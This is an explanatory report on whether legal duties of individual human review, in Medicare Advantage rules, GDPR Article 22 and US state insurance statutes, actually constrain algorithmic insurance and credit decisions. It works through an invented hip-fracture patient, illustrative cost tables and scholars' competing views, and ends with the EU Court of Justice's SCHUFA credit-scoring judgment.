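# Do Legal Requirements for Individual Human Review Constrain Algorithmic Decisions?

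## The rules and where an algorithm enters a decision

An individual-review requirement is a legal duty to decide a case on the person's own facts, to have a human decide it, or both. Legislators and regulators now apply these duties to decisions that software helps to make, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment or a bank grants a loan. The main examples are the US rules for Medicare Advantage (private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits under contract with the federal government), Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and a growing number of US state insurance laws. People disagree about whether these rules change which requests are refused or only add a human approval to a decision that software has already made.

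The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, surveyed 93 health insurers in 16 states. Of those that responded, 84% already used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before certain services begin. The figure comes from *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a survey of the law by KFF, a US health policy research organization.

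### One patient's case

Ruth Keller, an invented patient, is 82, has a Medicare Advantage plan, and has broken her hip. After surgery, her physician orders a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and physiotherapists would treat her every day. Insurers call this post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay. Her plan may let software approve the admission without anyone reading the request, because federal rules require a plan to involve a clinician only when it expects to refuse.

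On the day she arrives, a program compares her age, diagnosis, mobility and living arrangements with the records of past patients and predicts a stay of 17 days. This prediction is an algorithmic recommendation, meaning a score, prediction or proposed decision that software gives to a human or to a later step. A real tool of this kind, nH Predict, is at the centre of lawsuits against large insurers. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) regulates Medicare Advantage. Its memo *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) expressly permits plans to make such predictions.

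The plan then decides when to review her case again. It might approve seven days at first and use the predicted 17 days to schedule the review that could end her coverage for day 14. Software can do this scheduling on its own, and the federal rules barely regulate it. They govern what a plan must establish before it ends coverage, but the plan chooses when to consider ending it. A patient with the same injury and a prediction of 30 days might not face that review until her fourth week. However, plans cannot avoid the later steps by approving a stay in blocks and letting the last block run out. The regulations on coverage decisions and appeals, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces as they stood in May 2025, also count that as a termination of service.

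On day 14, a nurse who works for the plan reads the facility's notes. Ms Keller walks ten metres with a frame and cannot yet climb the two steps to her front door. The 17-day figure appears on the same screen. The nurse may extend the stay immediately, and in principle the software may too. But ending the stay requires somebody to reassess her condition before the notice goes out. The CMS memo does not specify who must do this, or whether reading the notes remotely is enough.

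If the nurse recommends stopping, the plan is moving toward an adverse determination (a decision to refuse, reduce or end coverage), and a human must now be involved. If the decision rests on medical necessity (whether the patient's condition justifies the service under the coverage rules), a physician "or other appropriate health care professional" must review it before the plan issues it. The reviewer needs a current licence and expertise suited to the service, but need not be a physician or share the specialty of Ms Keller's treating doctor. The regulation sets no minimum time for the review. It does not require the reviewer to examine her or telephone the facility, and it does not prohibit showing the reviewer the predicted date. The plan must also employ a medical director, a physician who is responsible for the clinical accuracy of all its medical-necessity decisions but need not see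 each one.

Suppose the reviewer agrees, and the plan makes day 17 the last day of coverage. The nursing facility must give Ms Keller a standard written notice at least two days earlier, so by day 15. Software can fill in this notice, which must state the date coverage ends, the date from which she must pay, and her rights of appeal. The notice need not include the facts of her case. The plan must send those in a second, detailed notice only if she appeals.

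If the notice arrives on day 15, Ms Keller has until noon on day 16 to appeal. The appeal goes to an independent review entity, an outside body under contract with CMS. The plan must send its records and the detailed notice that same day, and the entity must decide by the close of business on the day after it has the information, which here would be day 17. The plan has the burden of proving that ending coverage is correct. The entity must also ask for her views, which the termination rules do not require the plan to do beforehand. If she loses, she can ask the entity to reconsider, and after that she can go to an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council or a federal court. Meanwhile, she pays for the bed herself and recovers the money only if someone reverses the decision.

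### Four kinds of duty

Ms Keller's case runs into several different legal duties, which statutes often combine and which commentators tend to lump together as "human review".

A duty to use the individual's facts governs what goes into the decision. The plan has to consider Ms Keller's chart, including the two steps she cannot climb. The duty does not specify who or what must consider it, so a program that read the whole chart could arguably comply with no human present. Nor does the duty specify how much weight each fact should get. This matters for predictive tools, because a program that takes in her age and diagnosis is using facts about her, even though the 17-day figure comes from what happened to other people.

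A ban on decisions made by machine alone requires a person to take part, but it does not by itself specify what that person must know, read or be able to change. If a clerk with no medical training clicked "confirm", a person would have taken part, and the dispute would be over whether the clerk's role was large enough to satisfy the ban.

Other laws require a qualified professional to make any refusal. This prevents untrained clerks from issuing refusals, and it reserves scarce clinical time for the decisions that can hurt patients, because approvals can stay automatic. These laws don't specify how the professional reaches the refusal. The wording matters here because some laws require the professional to *make* the decision, whereas the Medicare regulation requires the professional to *review* one that the plan already expects to issue.

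Finally, a law may let the first decision stand and require the organization to offer human review afterwards. Such a duty helps only people who ask, and Ms Keller would have had less than a day to ask. Much also depends on who employs the reviewer. Her appeal goes to an outside body, but a right to human review can also mean a second look by the organization that refused.

None of these duties, taken alone, rules out nominal review, in which a human formally approves a decision without assessing the case.

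### The Medicare Advantage rules

The duty to use the individual's facts appears in section 422.101(c) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under paragraph (c)(1), a plan must base every medical-necessity decision on all of four things:

- the coverage criteria that the regulation allows, with no denial of basic benefits on any other criteria;
- whether the service is "reasonable and necessary" under the Medicare statute;
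- the enrollee's own record: past and present diagnoses, how well the person functions, what physicians have recommended, and the notes of those giving care;
- where appropriate, the involvement of the plan's medical director.

CMS adopted this text as a binding rule in April 2023 through a formal rulemaking, and it has applied to coverage since 1 January 2024. A separate regulation, section 422.566(d), requires a clinician to review refusals. A plan must satisfy both, so it breaks the rules if a physician signs a refusal that ignored the chart, or if a program reads the chart carefully but no clinician reviews the refusal.

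Paragraph (c) does not contain the word "algorithm". CMS connected it to software when explaining the paragraph. In the preamble to the 2023 rule, which Kristen Bond Dobson quotes in a legal commentary, the agency contrasted decisions based on a specific individual's circumstances with the use of "an algorithm or software that doesn't account for an individual's circumstances". Plans then asked whether this meant they could not use AI at all, and CMS answered in the memo of 6 February 2024, usually known as the FAQ.

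CMS answered that plans could use an algorithm to assist in coverage decisions. The plan remains responsible for ensuring that the tool complies with every rule on those decisions. CMS said that an algorithm does not comply if it decides coverage from a larger data set *instead of* the patient's history, the physician's recommendations or the clinical notes. This wording covers the crudest systems, but it is less clear how it applies to tools that combine the larger data set with the patient's own information, as most predictive tools do.

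The FAQ's main example is Ms Keller's situation. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end post-acute care on the prediction alone. The plan must find that the patient no longer meets the level-of-care requirements when services stop, and CMS wrote that only a reassessment of the individual patient, before the termination notice, can establish this. On a strict reading, the 17-day prediction therefore has no legal weight. If she still needs daily skilled care on day 17, coverage continues, and if she stopped needing it on day 12, the prediction adds nothing to the case for ending coverage. The prediction can still determine when the reassessment happens and what the reviewer expects to find.

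CMS applied the same reasoning to hospitals, where an algorithm alone cannot justify refusing an inpatient admission or downgrading it to an "observation stay". Where Medicare's own criteria are incomplete, a plan may write internal ones, but it must publish them with their evidence, and software may apply only the criteria the plan has published. A predictive model that effectively used a hidden criterion, or whose criteria changed as it learned from new data, would break the rule even if a clinician approved each result. This part of the FAQ constrains the algorithm directly, regardless of how careful the reviewer is.

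The FAQ has less legal force than the regulation because it is guidance, and the Medicare statute requires CMS to use a regulation when it changes a substantive legal standard on benefits. If CMS has read section 422.101(c) correctly, a plan that ends coverage based on a prediction alone violates that section rather than the FAQ. CMS can still audit plans and penalize them for violating the regulation.

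Neither regulation has since changed in a way that weakens these duties. CMS has amended section 422.101 several times since the FAQ, most recently in April 2026, but in July 2026 eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations, still showed paragraph (c)(1) in substantially the words quoted in the FAQ. CMS's summary of the April rule, *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), lists no change to medical-necessity decisions or clinician review. It does list the end of a related safeguard, as the committees that oversee each plan's use of prior authorization no longer need a health equity expert or an annual, published equity analysis.

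In April 2025, CMS amended the rules on coverage decisions in patients' favour. Some plans had argued that decisions they made while a patient was already receiving care, mostly in hospital, fell outside the legal definition of a coverage decision, so the patient had no right to appeal. CMS clarified that these are coverage decisions and carry rights to notice and appeal, which the Coalition to Preserve Rehabilitation welcomed (CPR, 2025).

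No more detailed guidance on AI has replaced the FAQ, and KFF still described it in May 2026 as part of the federal standards. In 2024, CMS proposed "guardrails" for AI in Medicare Advantage to address bias and discrimination, but CMS (2025) announced that it would not finalize them. The agency did not rule out later rules, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage final rule excludes anti-obesity drug coverage under Medicare, Medicaid*, a trade press report that quotes the agency's explanation.

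### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under European law, by contrast, the test in Article 22 is whether a human took part in the decision. The article does not list facts that a decision-maker must weigh or require professional skill. It applies across the economy, to lenders and employers as well as insurers.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling counts as automated processing. The GDPR's introductory text gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Although Article 22(1) is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, which binds an organization whether or not anyone objects.

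Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition on solely automated decisions if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), an organization that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention from the organization, express a point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorized by EU or national law, the safeguards are those in that law. A further paragraph restricts solely automated decisions that use health data, so a European health insurer would usually need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

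The GDPR contains two of the four duties, a ban on decisions by machine alone and an offer of human review afterwards, and they operate as alternatives. A lender that lets software refuse loans under the contract exception must offer each applicant human review on request. If an employee considers each refusal first, the decision is no longer solely automated, so neither the ban nor the Article 22(3) safeguards apply. The applicant keeps the GDPR's general rights, such as access to personal data and correction of errors, but has no right under Article 22 to a second human review.

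Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on what the employee does. The involvement must be meaningful, which means that someone with the authority, information and time to change the decision actually considers the case. Article 22 does not contain the word "meaningful"; regulators and courts have had to supply it. An organization has an incentive to claim that its employees meet the test, because the article does not apply if they do. Under the Medicare rules, by contrast, Ms Keller's plan must use her facts however many people take part in the decision.

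### State insurance law in the United States

Each US state regulates the insurance sold within it. The most widespread state measure on AI is a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023, which does not require human review of individual cases. The bulletin is a template and has no force until a state's regulator issues its own version. KFF counted at least 25 states with guidance derived from it by early April 2026.

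The bulletin covers all lines of state-regulated insurance, from car insurance to health, and every stage from pricing to claims. It reminds insurers that decisions AI makes or supports must comply with existing law, including the laws against unfair trade practices and discrimination. The rest is mainly about governance. Insurers should adopt written policies on how they use AI, set up controls against harmful outcomes, test their systems, and keep records that a regulator can ask to see, including records on tools from outside vendors. Human involvement is one of the factors an insurer should weigh when deciding how strict its controls need to be. An insurer whose software refused claims without human involvement could comply with the bulletin if it governed the system well and no other law prohibited this.

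The other possible legal obstacle is usually a statute on utilization review, the process in which insurers judge whether care is medically necessary. Several states have rewritten these statutes to address AI, and the differences between them correspond closely to the four duties.

Alabama's law focuses on the facts behind a decision, requiring insurers that use AI for prior authorization to ensure that decisions rest on the enrollee's clinical history and circumstances. Illinois bars insurers from relying solely on an automated process and allows only a "clinical peer" to make an adverse determination on medical necessity.

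California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, combines more of these elements. An AI tool must base its determination on the individual's medical history and clinical circumstances, and not solely on a group data set. Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may deny care as not medically necessary. Insurers must also periodically reassess and revise the tool to keep it accurate.

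Arizona's statute, in force since July 2026, comes closest to regulating the reviewer's state of mind. A medical director must individually review each denial on grounds of medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas's 2025 law instead regulates the software. It bars an automated system from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly", and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's system at any time. The word "partly" could make this ban much broader than the bans on sole reliance elsewhere, but the law does not specify whether a system has "partly" made a determination when a doctor reads its prediction before issuing a denial.

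According to KFF, almost all of these statutes cover only medical necessity. If software refuses a claim because the policy excludes the treatment or because a form arrived late, the clinician requirement often does not apply, even though the patient is still left without coverage.

State law also leaves out a large share of insured people. Most workers with coverage through an employer are in self-insured plans, in which the employer pays medical claims from its own funds and hires an insurance company only to administer the plan. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a 1974 federal law, exempts private employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects that it would also preempt, or override, state rules on AI in claims review. Two people in Arizona could therefore carry cards from the same insurance company, and the state's statute might protect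 only the one whose employer bought insurance from that company.

Workers in self-insured plans have some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not yet explained what this means when software reviews them. The Affordable Care Act adds a right to have an independent body review a denial, but this is again human review after the decision, and only for those who request it.

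Medicare Advantage lies outside the state statutes as well. Federal standards for these plans displace state law except on licensing and solvency, so even if Ms Keller lived in Sacramento, she would have to rely on section 422.101(c) and the appeal to the independent review entity. States have more discretion under Medicaid, the joint federal and state programme for people on low incomes. Federal rules require Medicaid managed care plans to have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any denial, and states can add conditions on AI through their contracts with the plans.

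Congress could narrow the states' role further. The Trump administration has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that the administration considers "cumbersome", but to spare the general laws that states use to prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF considers it an open question whether the utilization-review statutes would be preempted or spared.

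## Three views of what review requirements achieve

Seven US states (Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington) passed rules on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), and more than a dozen states now have such rules. The seven new laws share the principle that an algorithm does not make the final decision to deny coverage.

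People disagree about what that principle does for a patient like Ms Keller. Regulators and insurers, for different reasons, describe human review as a real limit on refusals. Several scholars expect review to be mostly nominal. Others think individual review is the wrong thing to require, because a different rule would protect people better or because they doubt that human judgment improves on the machine's.

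### The requirements bind

Regulators treat this as a legal question. CMS forbids plans to end care on a prediction alone, even if the prediction is accurate. State legislators have set similar rules. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes a Washington statute, in effect since June 2026, that allows only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional to deny a prior authorization request on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must evaluate the enrollee's clinical history, and AI cannot be the sole basis for the denial.

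Some patient advocates also think such laws are worth defending. In *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*, the National Health Law Program warns that federal pressure could push states toward weaker reforms that insurers would find easier to evade. This warning assumes that the current laws are harder to evade.

Insurers say they already work this way. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers often assert that medical professionals make the final decision to deny. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*. UnitedHealth, which faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, describes its process similarly.

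Cordani's assurance could be true even if software had picked out every claim that Cigna refused. Cigna's PXDX system flags a claim when the diagnosis and treatment codes do not match, and Schwarcz (2026), in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI*, classes it as a traditional algorithm that applies rules people wrote. Not all insurers could give the same assurance. In a survey that the National Health Law Program cites, about three quarters of health plans reported using AI for prior authorization approvals, and about 8 to 12% reported using it to support denials.

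Regulators' and insurers' claims are also in tension. A regulator who says that the rule binds expects it to change how plans behave, while an insurer who says that physicians were already deciding every refusal implies that the rule changes nothing.

If a review requirement does change what plans do, it probably works through accountability, through the record, or through cost.

The simplest view is that review requirements create accountability. Unlike software, a professional who signs a refusal has a name and a licence. If Ms Keller goes home and falls on her front steps, her family can ask why that person thought she could manage them. A reviewer who expects that question has a reason to read the chart before signing, and perhaps to refuse to sign. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing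 assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious official looked into the result.

The record matters because it gives the patient something to dispute. If Ms Keller appeals, the plan's detailed notice must set out its reasons and the criteria it applied, as CMS points out. "The model predicted 17 days" would not be enough. Someone has to write down what Ms Keller can and cannot do, and if they write that she walks unaided, her physiotherapist can answer that she walks ten metres with a frame. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a general individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern the systems as a whole. Utah's new law requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state's insurance department and on their public websites,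 PYMNTS reports, so even before an appeal a patient can at least suspect that there is something to contest.

Mello and colleagues note that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they struggle to understand the denial letters. The record could still constrain a plan that cannot predict who will appeal, but the effect may be weak if the plan knows that few people do.

The cost argument starts from the fact that only refusals need a clinician, whose time costs money. Huq is sceptical of a right to a human decision but accepts that it would act as friction. Each further use of a power costs more when a person is involved than when only machines are.

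An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. If a reviewing physician costs an insurer $150 an hour, a 15-minute review costs $37.50, and a 1.2-second review, the average that a ProPublica investigation reported for physicians at Cigna, costs 5 cents. The table gives the insurer's gain or loss from refusing a service, after paying for the review.

| Service refused | After a 1.2-second review | After a 15-minute review |
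|---|---|---|
| A $20 test | gains $19.95 | loses $17.50 |
| A $5,000 stay | gains $4,999.95 | gains $4,962.50 |

At 1.2 seconds each, the physician can refuse 3,000 $20 tests in an hour and save the insurer $60,000 for $150 in pay. At 15 minutes each, the same refusals take 750 hours and cost $112,500, so the insurer would do better to pay for the tests. The insurer breaks even at eight minutes per review, or sooner if some reviews end in approval. If the physician approves half of the requests after a 15-minute review, each refusal costs $75 in physician time, and the insurer loses money by reviewing any test that costs less than that.

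Real review would reduce the insurer's saving from refusing the $5,000 stay by less than 1%. The cost of review alone should therefore deter bulk refusals of cheap services but do almost nothing to protect Ms Keller, who has to rely on the signature and the record. Even for cheap services the deterrent is imperfect, because an insurer might refuse a $20 test at a loss if doctors then ordered fewer of them.

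Reviews can also get shorter. Mello and colleagues describe tools that assemble the evidence and summarize the file for the reviewer. If a summary cut the review from 15 minutes to three, it would cost $7.50, and refusing the $20 test would save money again. They report a wider fear that AI could "supercharge a flawed process" by making reviews cheaper to conduct.

### Review becomes a formality

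The cost example assumes that the physician spends 15 minutes, but the laws do not require that. Daniel Schwarcz, who teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a human to sign off on AI-proposed decisions without specifying what signing off means. In his own essay, Schwarcz writes that the state physician-review statutes do not specify how long the reviewer must spend, what she must read, whether she can disagree with the algorithm without being penalized, or how anyone would know. He criticizes the Medicare rules for the same reason. As he reads them, CMS clarified only that an algorithm cannot be the sole basis for a decision, and a physician who spent 1.2 seconds on each case might technically meet that standard.

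Parts of this are overstated. Washington's statute requires reviewers to evaluate the patient's clinical history, and CMS requires a plan to reassess the patient before ending post-acute care, which cannot be done in 1.2 seconds. But neither requirement resolves the last item on the list, how anyone would know whether the review had taken place. Ms Keller would receive the same standard notice whether her plan had reassessed her carefully or had not looked at her case.

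Schwarcz doubts that better drafting would easily solve this, because meaningful review happens in the reviewer's mind and rules can regulate only its outward signs. A minimum review time can lead reviewers to focus on the time. Requiring them to open the full file cannot make them read it. If a regulator monitors overrides (human departures from the algorithm's recommendation), a low rate could mean the algorithm is accurate or the reviewers have given up. Written reasons are also weak evidence of meaningful review, now that generative AI can produce them.

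A competent clinician may approve a wrong refusal partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own assessment would have differed. Suppose the clinician reviewing Ms Keller's case would have estimated 24 days from the chart alone. After seeing 17 on the screen, the clinician may estimate 19. Schwarcz attributes this kind of shift to anchoring, which can influence even people who consciously discount the number. Agreeing is also easier, because a reviewer who disagrees must find reasons, often document them, and take personal responsibility for the departure.

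Even a careful reviewer who relies on a software summary of the file will miss the two steps at Ms Keller's front door if the summary leaves them out. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that professionals assess complex requests without a software summary.

The strength of these effects is less certain than some critics imply. Huq wrote in 2020 that there was not yet strong empirical evidence of automation bias with machine learning. Schwarcz, writing in 2026, relies on decades of behavioural research, but much of it concerns other kinds of recommendation. Measured override rates appear later in this report.

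Workload could produce the same result without any bias. A reviewer with a quota of 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If disagreeing with the software takes 24 minutes of reading and writing, one disagreement uses up the time for three files, and a reviewer who disagrees often will miss the quota. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has made a similar point about the system that polices Gmail accounts, whose overseers have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Insurers have a further reason to press their reviewers, because refusals save them money.

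Even an unhurried and independent reviewer sees only the cases the software sends, when it sends them. Suppose Ms Keller and another patient both need daily care until day 28, and reviewers wrongly end care in one review out of ten, whatever the software predicts. Ms Keller's 17-day prediction triggers reviews on days 14, 17 and 20, while the other patient's 30-day prediction triggers one review, on day 27. Ms Keller's chance of losing coverage too early is 27%, compared with 10% for the other patient, because she faces the same risk three times. The algorithm's prediction has nearly tripled her risk even though no reviewer deferred to it. Reading each chart more carefully would lower both figures but not remove the gap.

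Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies and found that they share the untested assumption that people can do this job. Green argues from research on human oversight that people mostly cannot. A rule against "solely" automated decisions is especially easy to avoid, because it no longer applies once an agency adds a person who approves everything. The same tactic works against Article 22 of the GDPR wherever the test of meaningful human involvement is lax.

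Green argues that human review requirements are harmful as well as ineffective. They make it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to reject, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. When an error gets through, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. On this view, the requirements weaken the accountability they were supposed to create. A named physician does answer for Ms Keller's refusal, but did not choose the software, set the quota or decide when to review her case. The people who did become harder to blame. Green would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it.

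The critics have not persuaded many legislators. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government, and that policymakers have not examined closely enough whether this safeguard keeps anyone accountable.

### Individual review is the wrong thing to require

If Ms Keller's reviewer had enough time, read every page and never saw the predicted date, critics of nominal review would have few objections left. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, would still ask why the law should guarantee Ms Keller a human decision if a good program would make fewer mistakes.

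Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose a model's design, select and label its training data, and maintain it in use. If any human contribution were enough, every automated refusal would count as a human decision. A right to a human decision therefore has to mean a right to human judgment after the software has classified a particular person, and its defenders need to explain why human judgment matters at that point.

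Huq rejects the obvious explanation for requiring human review, that it makes decisions more accurate. US constitutional law entitles people to a process with an acceptably low error rate, not to a correct decision in every case. Huq reads the evidence as showing that, on tasks either a person or a program could do, the program will often make fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful grants, so adding a person could make decisions less accurate on average. In 2018, under community pressure, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at predicting which water pipes were defective. The city found far fewer defective pipes once people made the choices instead.

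Huq also rejects the idea that only a human can treat someone as an individual, since software can take in personal facts and people generalize all the time. Huq sees no obvious objection to using population data for a prediction, but allows a narrow exception when the question is what actually happened and the answer will assign responsibility. The example is a laptop whose screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been red. The owner, who is elsewhere and knows only how often the screen is blue, would believe it was blue either way.

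Huq applies the distinction to blame and deterrence, where evidence of the owner's kind does not give people a reason to behave well. Huq does not discuss insurance, but the distinction also fits Ms Keller's case. Her need for daily skilled care on day 17 depends on her condition that day. A prediction made on the day she arrived would still be 17 days even if she had since caught pneumonia, much like the owner's belief about the screen. This is a good argument for the CMS rule that a plan must reassess the patient, but a weaker one for human review, because a program that read her chart on day 17 would also be using evidence of her current condition.

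The remaining argument for human review is that it protects dignity. Huq doubts that people feel more respected by an official who judges them in a few minutes, perhaps dislikes them, and hears about their failings in front of others. An impersonal program might spare them that. Huq concludes that where a machine is suited to the task, people should have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a tool that does not rely on flawed data, meets industry standards, and complies with due process, privacy and equality. In 2020, Huq still opposed using machines for decisions with an ethical component and for those with too little data or nothing measurable to predict.

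*A Right to a Human Decision* deals with governments that hand out benefits or use coercion, and does not address private companies. This limit matters because a private insurer gains when its software errs toward refusal, so it has less reason to correct that error than an error toward approval.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the argument further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese wants public bodies to design their tools carefully, test them before use and audit them repeatedly, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. Many people already wait years for a human decision from an overloaded agency.

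A critic can give up on the right to a human decision without preferring decisions by machines. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) examines the purposes claimed for Article 22, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right has achieved none of them. The paper calls for other legal mechanisms to foster human agency, because a person in the loop is no longer enough to secure it.

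Mello and colleagues make the closest proposal to Coglianese's for health insurance. They want insurers to vet tools before adopting them and monitor them afterwards, with the closest scrutiny for any tool that could wrongly flag a request as not qualifying. Many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias. Mello and colleagues consider meaningful oversight unrealistic at one large insurer with about 1,000 AI tools. But they also want a thorough human review before every denial, so they would regulate the tools in addition to requiring individual review.

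Another approach is to make wrong refusals cost the insurer more. Schwarcz explains that under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim and loses in court generally pays only what it already owed. Suppose it wrongly refuses 100 claims of $1,000 each, and ten people sue and win. It pays them $10,000 and keeps $90,000, before legal costs. The law of bad faith is meant to make this unprofitable by letting policyholders recover more than the unpaid claim. In most states, the policyholder must first show that the refusal was wrong. Schwarcz proposes that courts give more weight to how the insurer reached its decision, and treat heavily automated denials without meaningful human oversight as powerful evidence of bad faith.

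The case for regulating error rates is incomplete because someone must decide what counts as an error. Mello and colleagues warn that a tool trained on an insurer's past decisions treats the insurer's past denials as correct. Such a tool could score very well on accuracy by repeating the insurer's mistakes. An auditor would need an independent judgment of whether Ms Keller still needed care, most likely from a clinician who examines her or reads her chart. Regulating the tool may therefore still require careful human review of at least a sample of cases.

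Others reject the comparison between human and machine error. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They say these are missing from the common argument that human judgment is so poor that machines must be an improvement. Their objection is strongest where a decision calls for moral judgment, such as how much risk a patient should run at home, and weaker where the question is largely one of fact, such as whether she can climb two steps.

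Schwarcz makes a stronger reply by conceding that AI may often assess coverage more reliably than people, and that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone because they overrule it when it is right. Schwarcz still wants a human to consider every denial. Research on procedural justice finds that people care whether a process was fair even when they lose, and Schwarcz argues that a patient whose claim no person considered has been "judged without being seen", even if the refusal was correct. Uploading documents to a portal does not give her a hearing if no person considers them. Schwarcz acknowledges that many people now feel understood by chatbots, but answers that a chatbot's user stays in charge of her own life, while an insurer exercises power over what a patient is owed.

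If that is right, review could be worth requiring even if it never changed a refusal, but only if the reviewer actually considered the case. A physician who spends 1.2 seconds on Ms Keller's file gives her neither the attention that Schwarcz thinks she is owed nor the well-tested decision that Huq would offer instead.

### The questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no evidence will settle it. Much of it, though, depends on six questions of fact.

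1. Can the law tell a real review from a formality? If courts and auditors cannot, a plan can comply with a signature, and the cost of refusing stays close to 5 cents.
2. Do human reviewers depart from what the algorithm recommends, and are they right when they do? Critics of nominal review fear that reviewers defer too much, while doubters of human judgment fear that they overrule correct recommendations.
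3. Do regulators enforce the requirement? CMS can call a refusal unlawful, but a plan that expects no audit has little reason to change.
4. What have lawsuits over missing review achieved? They test whether a patient can use the record, and whether blame reaches the company or stops at the reviewer.
5. Have denials and other outcomes changed since the rules took effect? If cost is what deters insurers, refusals of cheap services should have fallen most.
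6. Can a requirement be written so that review matters? If so, the critics of nominal review have found a drafting problem. If not, the case for regulating the tool or the insurer's incentives becomes much stronger.

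## Can the law tell a real review from a formality?

European data protection authorities wrote a test for nominal review in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Under their guidelines on automated decisions, issued through the Article 29 Working Party, their coordinating body at the time, an organization cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the software's output and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

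Under the guidelines, oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Organizations should also record how much people are involved in the decision and at what stage.

A regulator can fairly easily check whether an employee has the authority to change a result, by reading the staff instructions and asking whether the software allows it. It is harder to establish whether the employee considered the data, because attentive and inattentive reviewers can leave identical files. The guidelines set no minimum time for a review and no expected rate of disagreement, so courts have had to work out what counts as proof.

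### When the score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice found a way to apply Article 22 without examining a reviewer's thinking.

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with credit scores. To predict whether a person will repay a loan, it places them in a group with similar characteristics and looks at how that group has behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

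Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court reasoned that the law would have a gap if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its logic, and the lender might owe her one but could not give it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as a decision.

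The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Article 22's automation condition was easy to satisfy because SCHUFA's software produced the score. The court found that the score affected people significantly, relying on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score is too low. It concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by treating the score as preparation for somebody else's decision.

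After this judgment, a lender can no longer rely solely on saying that its staff decide. If a low score nearly always leads to refusal, the scoring company has made an automated decision and needs one of the Article 22 exceptions, even if a loan officer with full authority opens every file. The best rebuttal would be evidence that people with low scores do get loans.

The judgment does not specify how many low scores a bank would have to overrule before it no longer draws strongly on the score. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the Wiesbaden judges' description of how lenders behave. "Almost all" describes that case and is not a legal threshold, so it is unclear whether overruling one low score in five would be enough.

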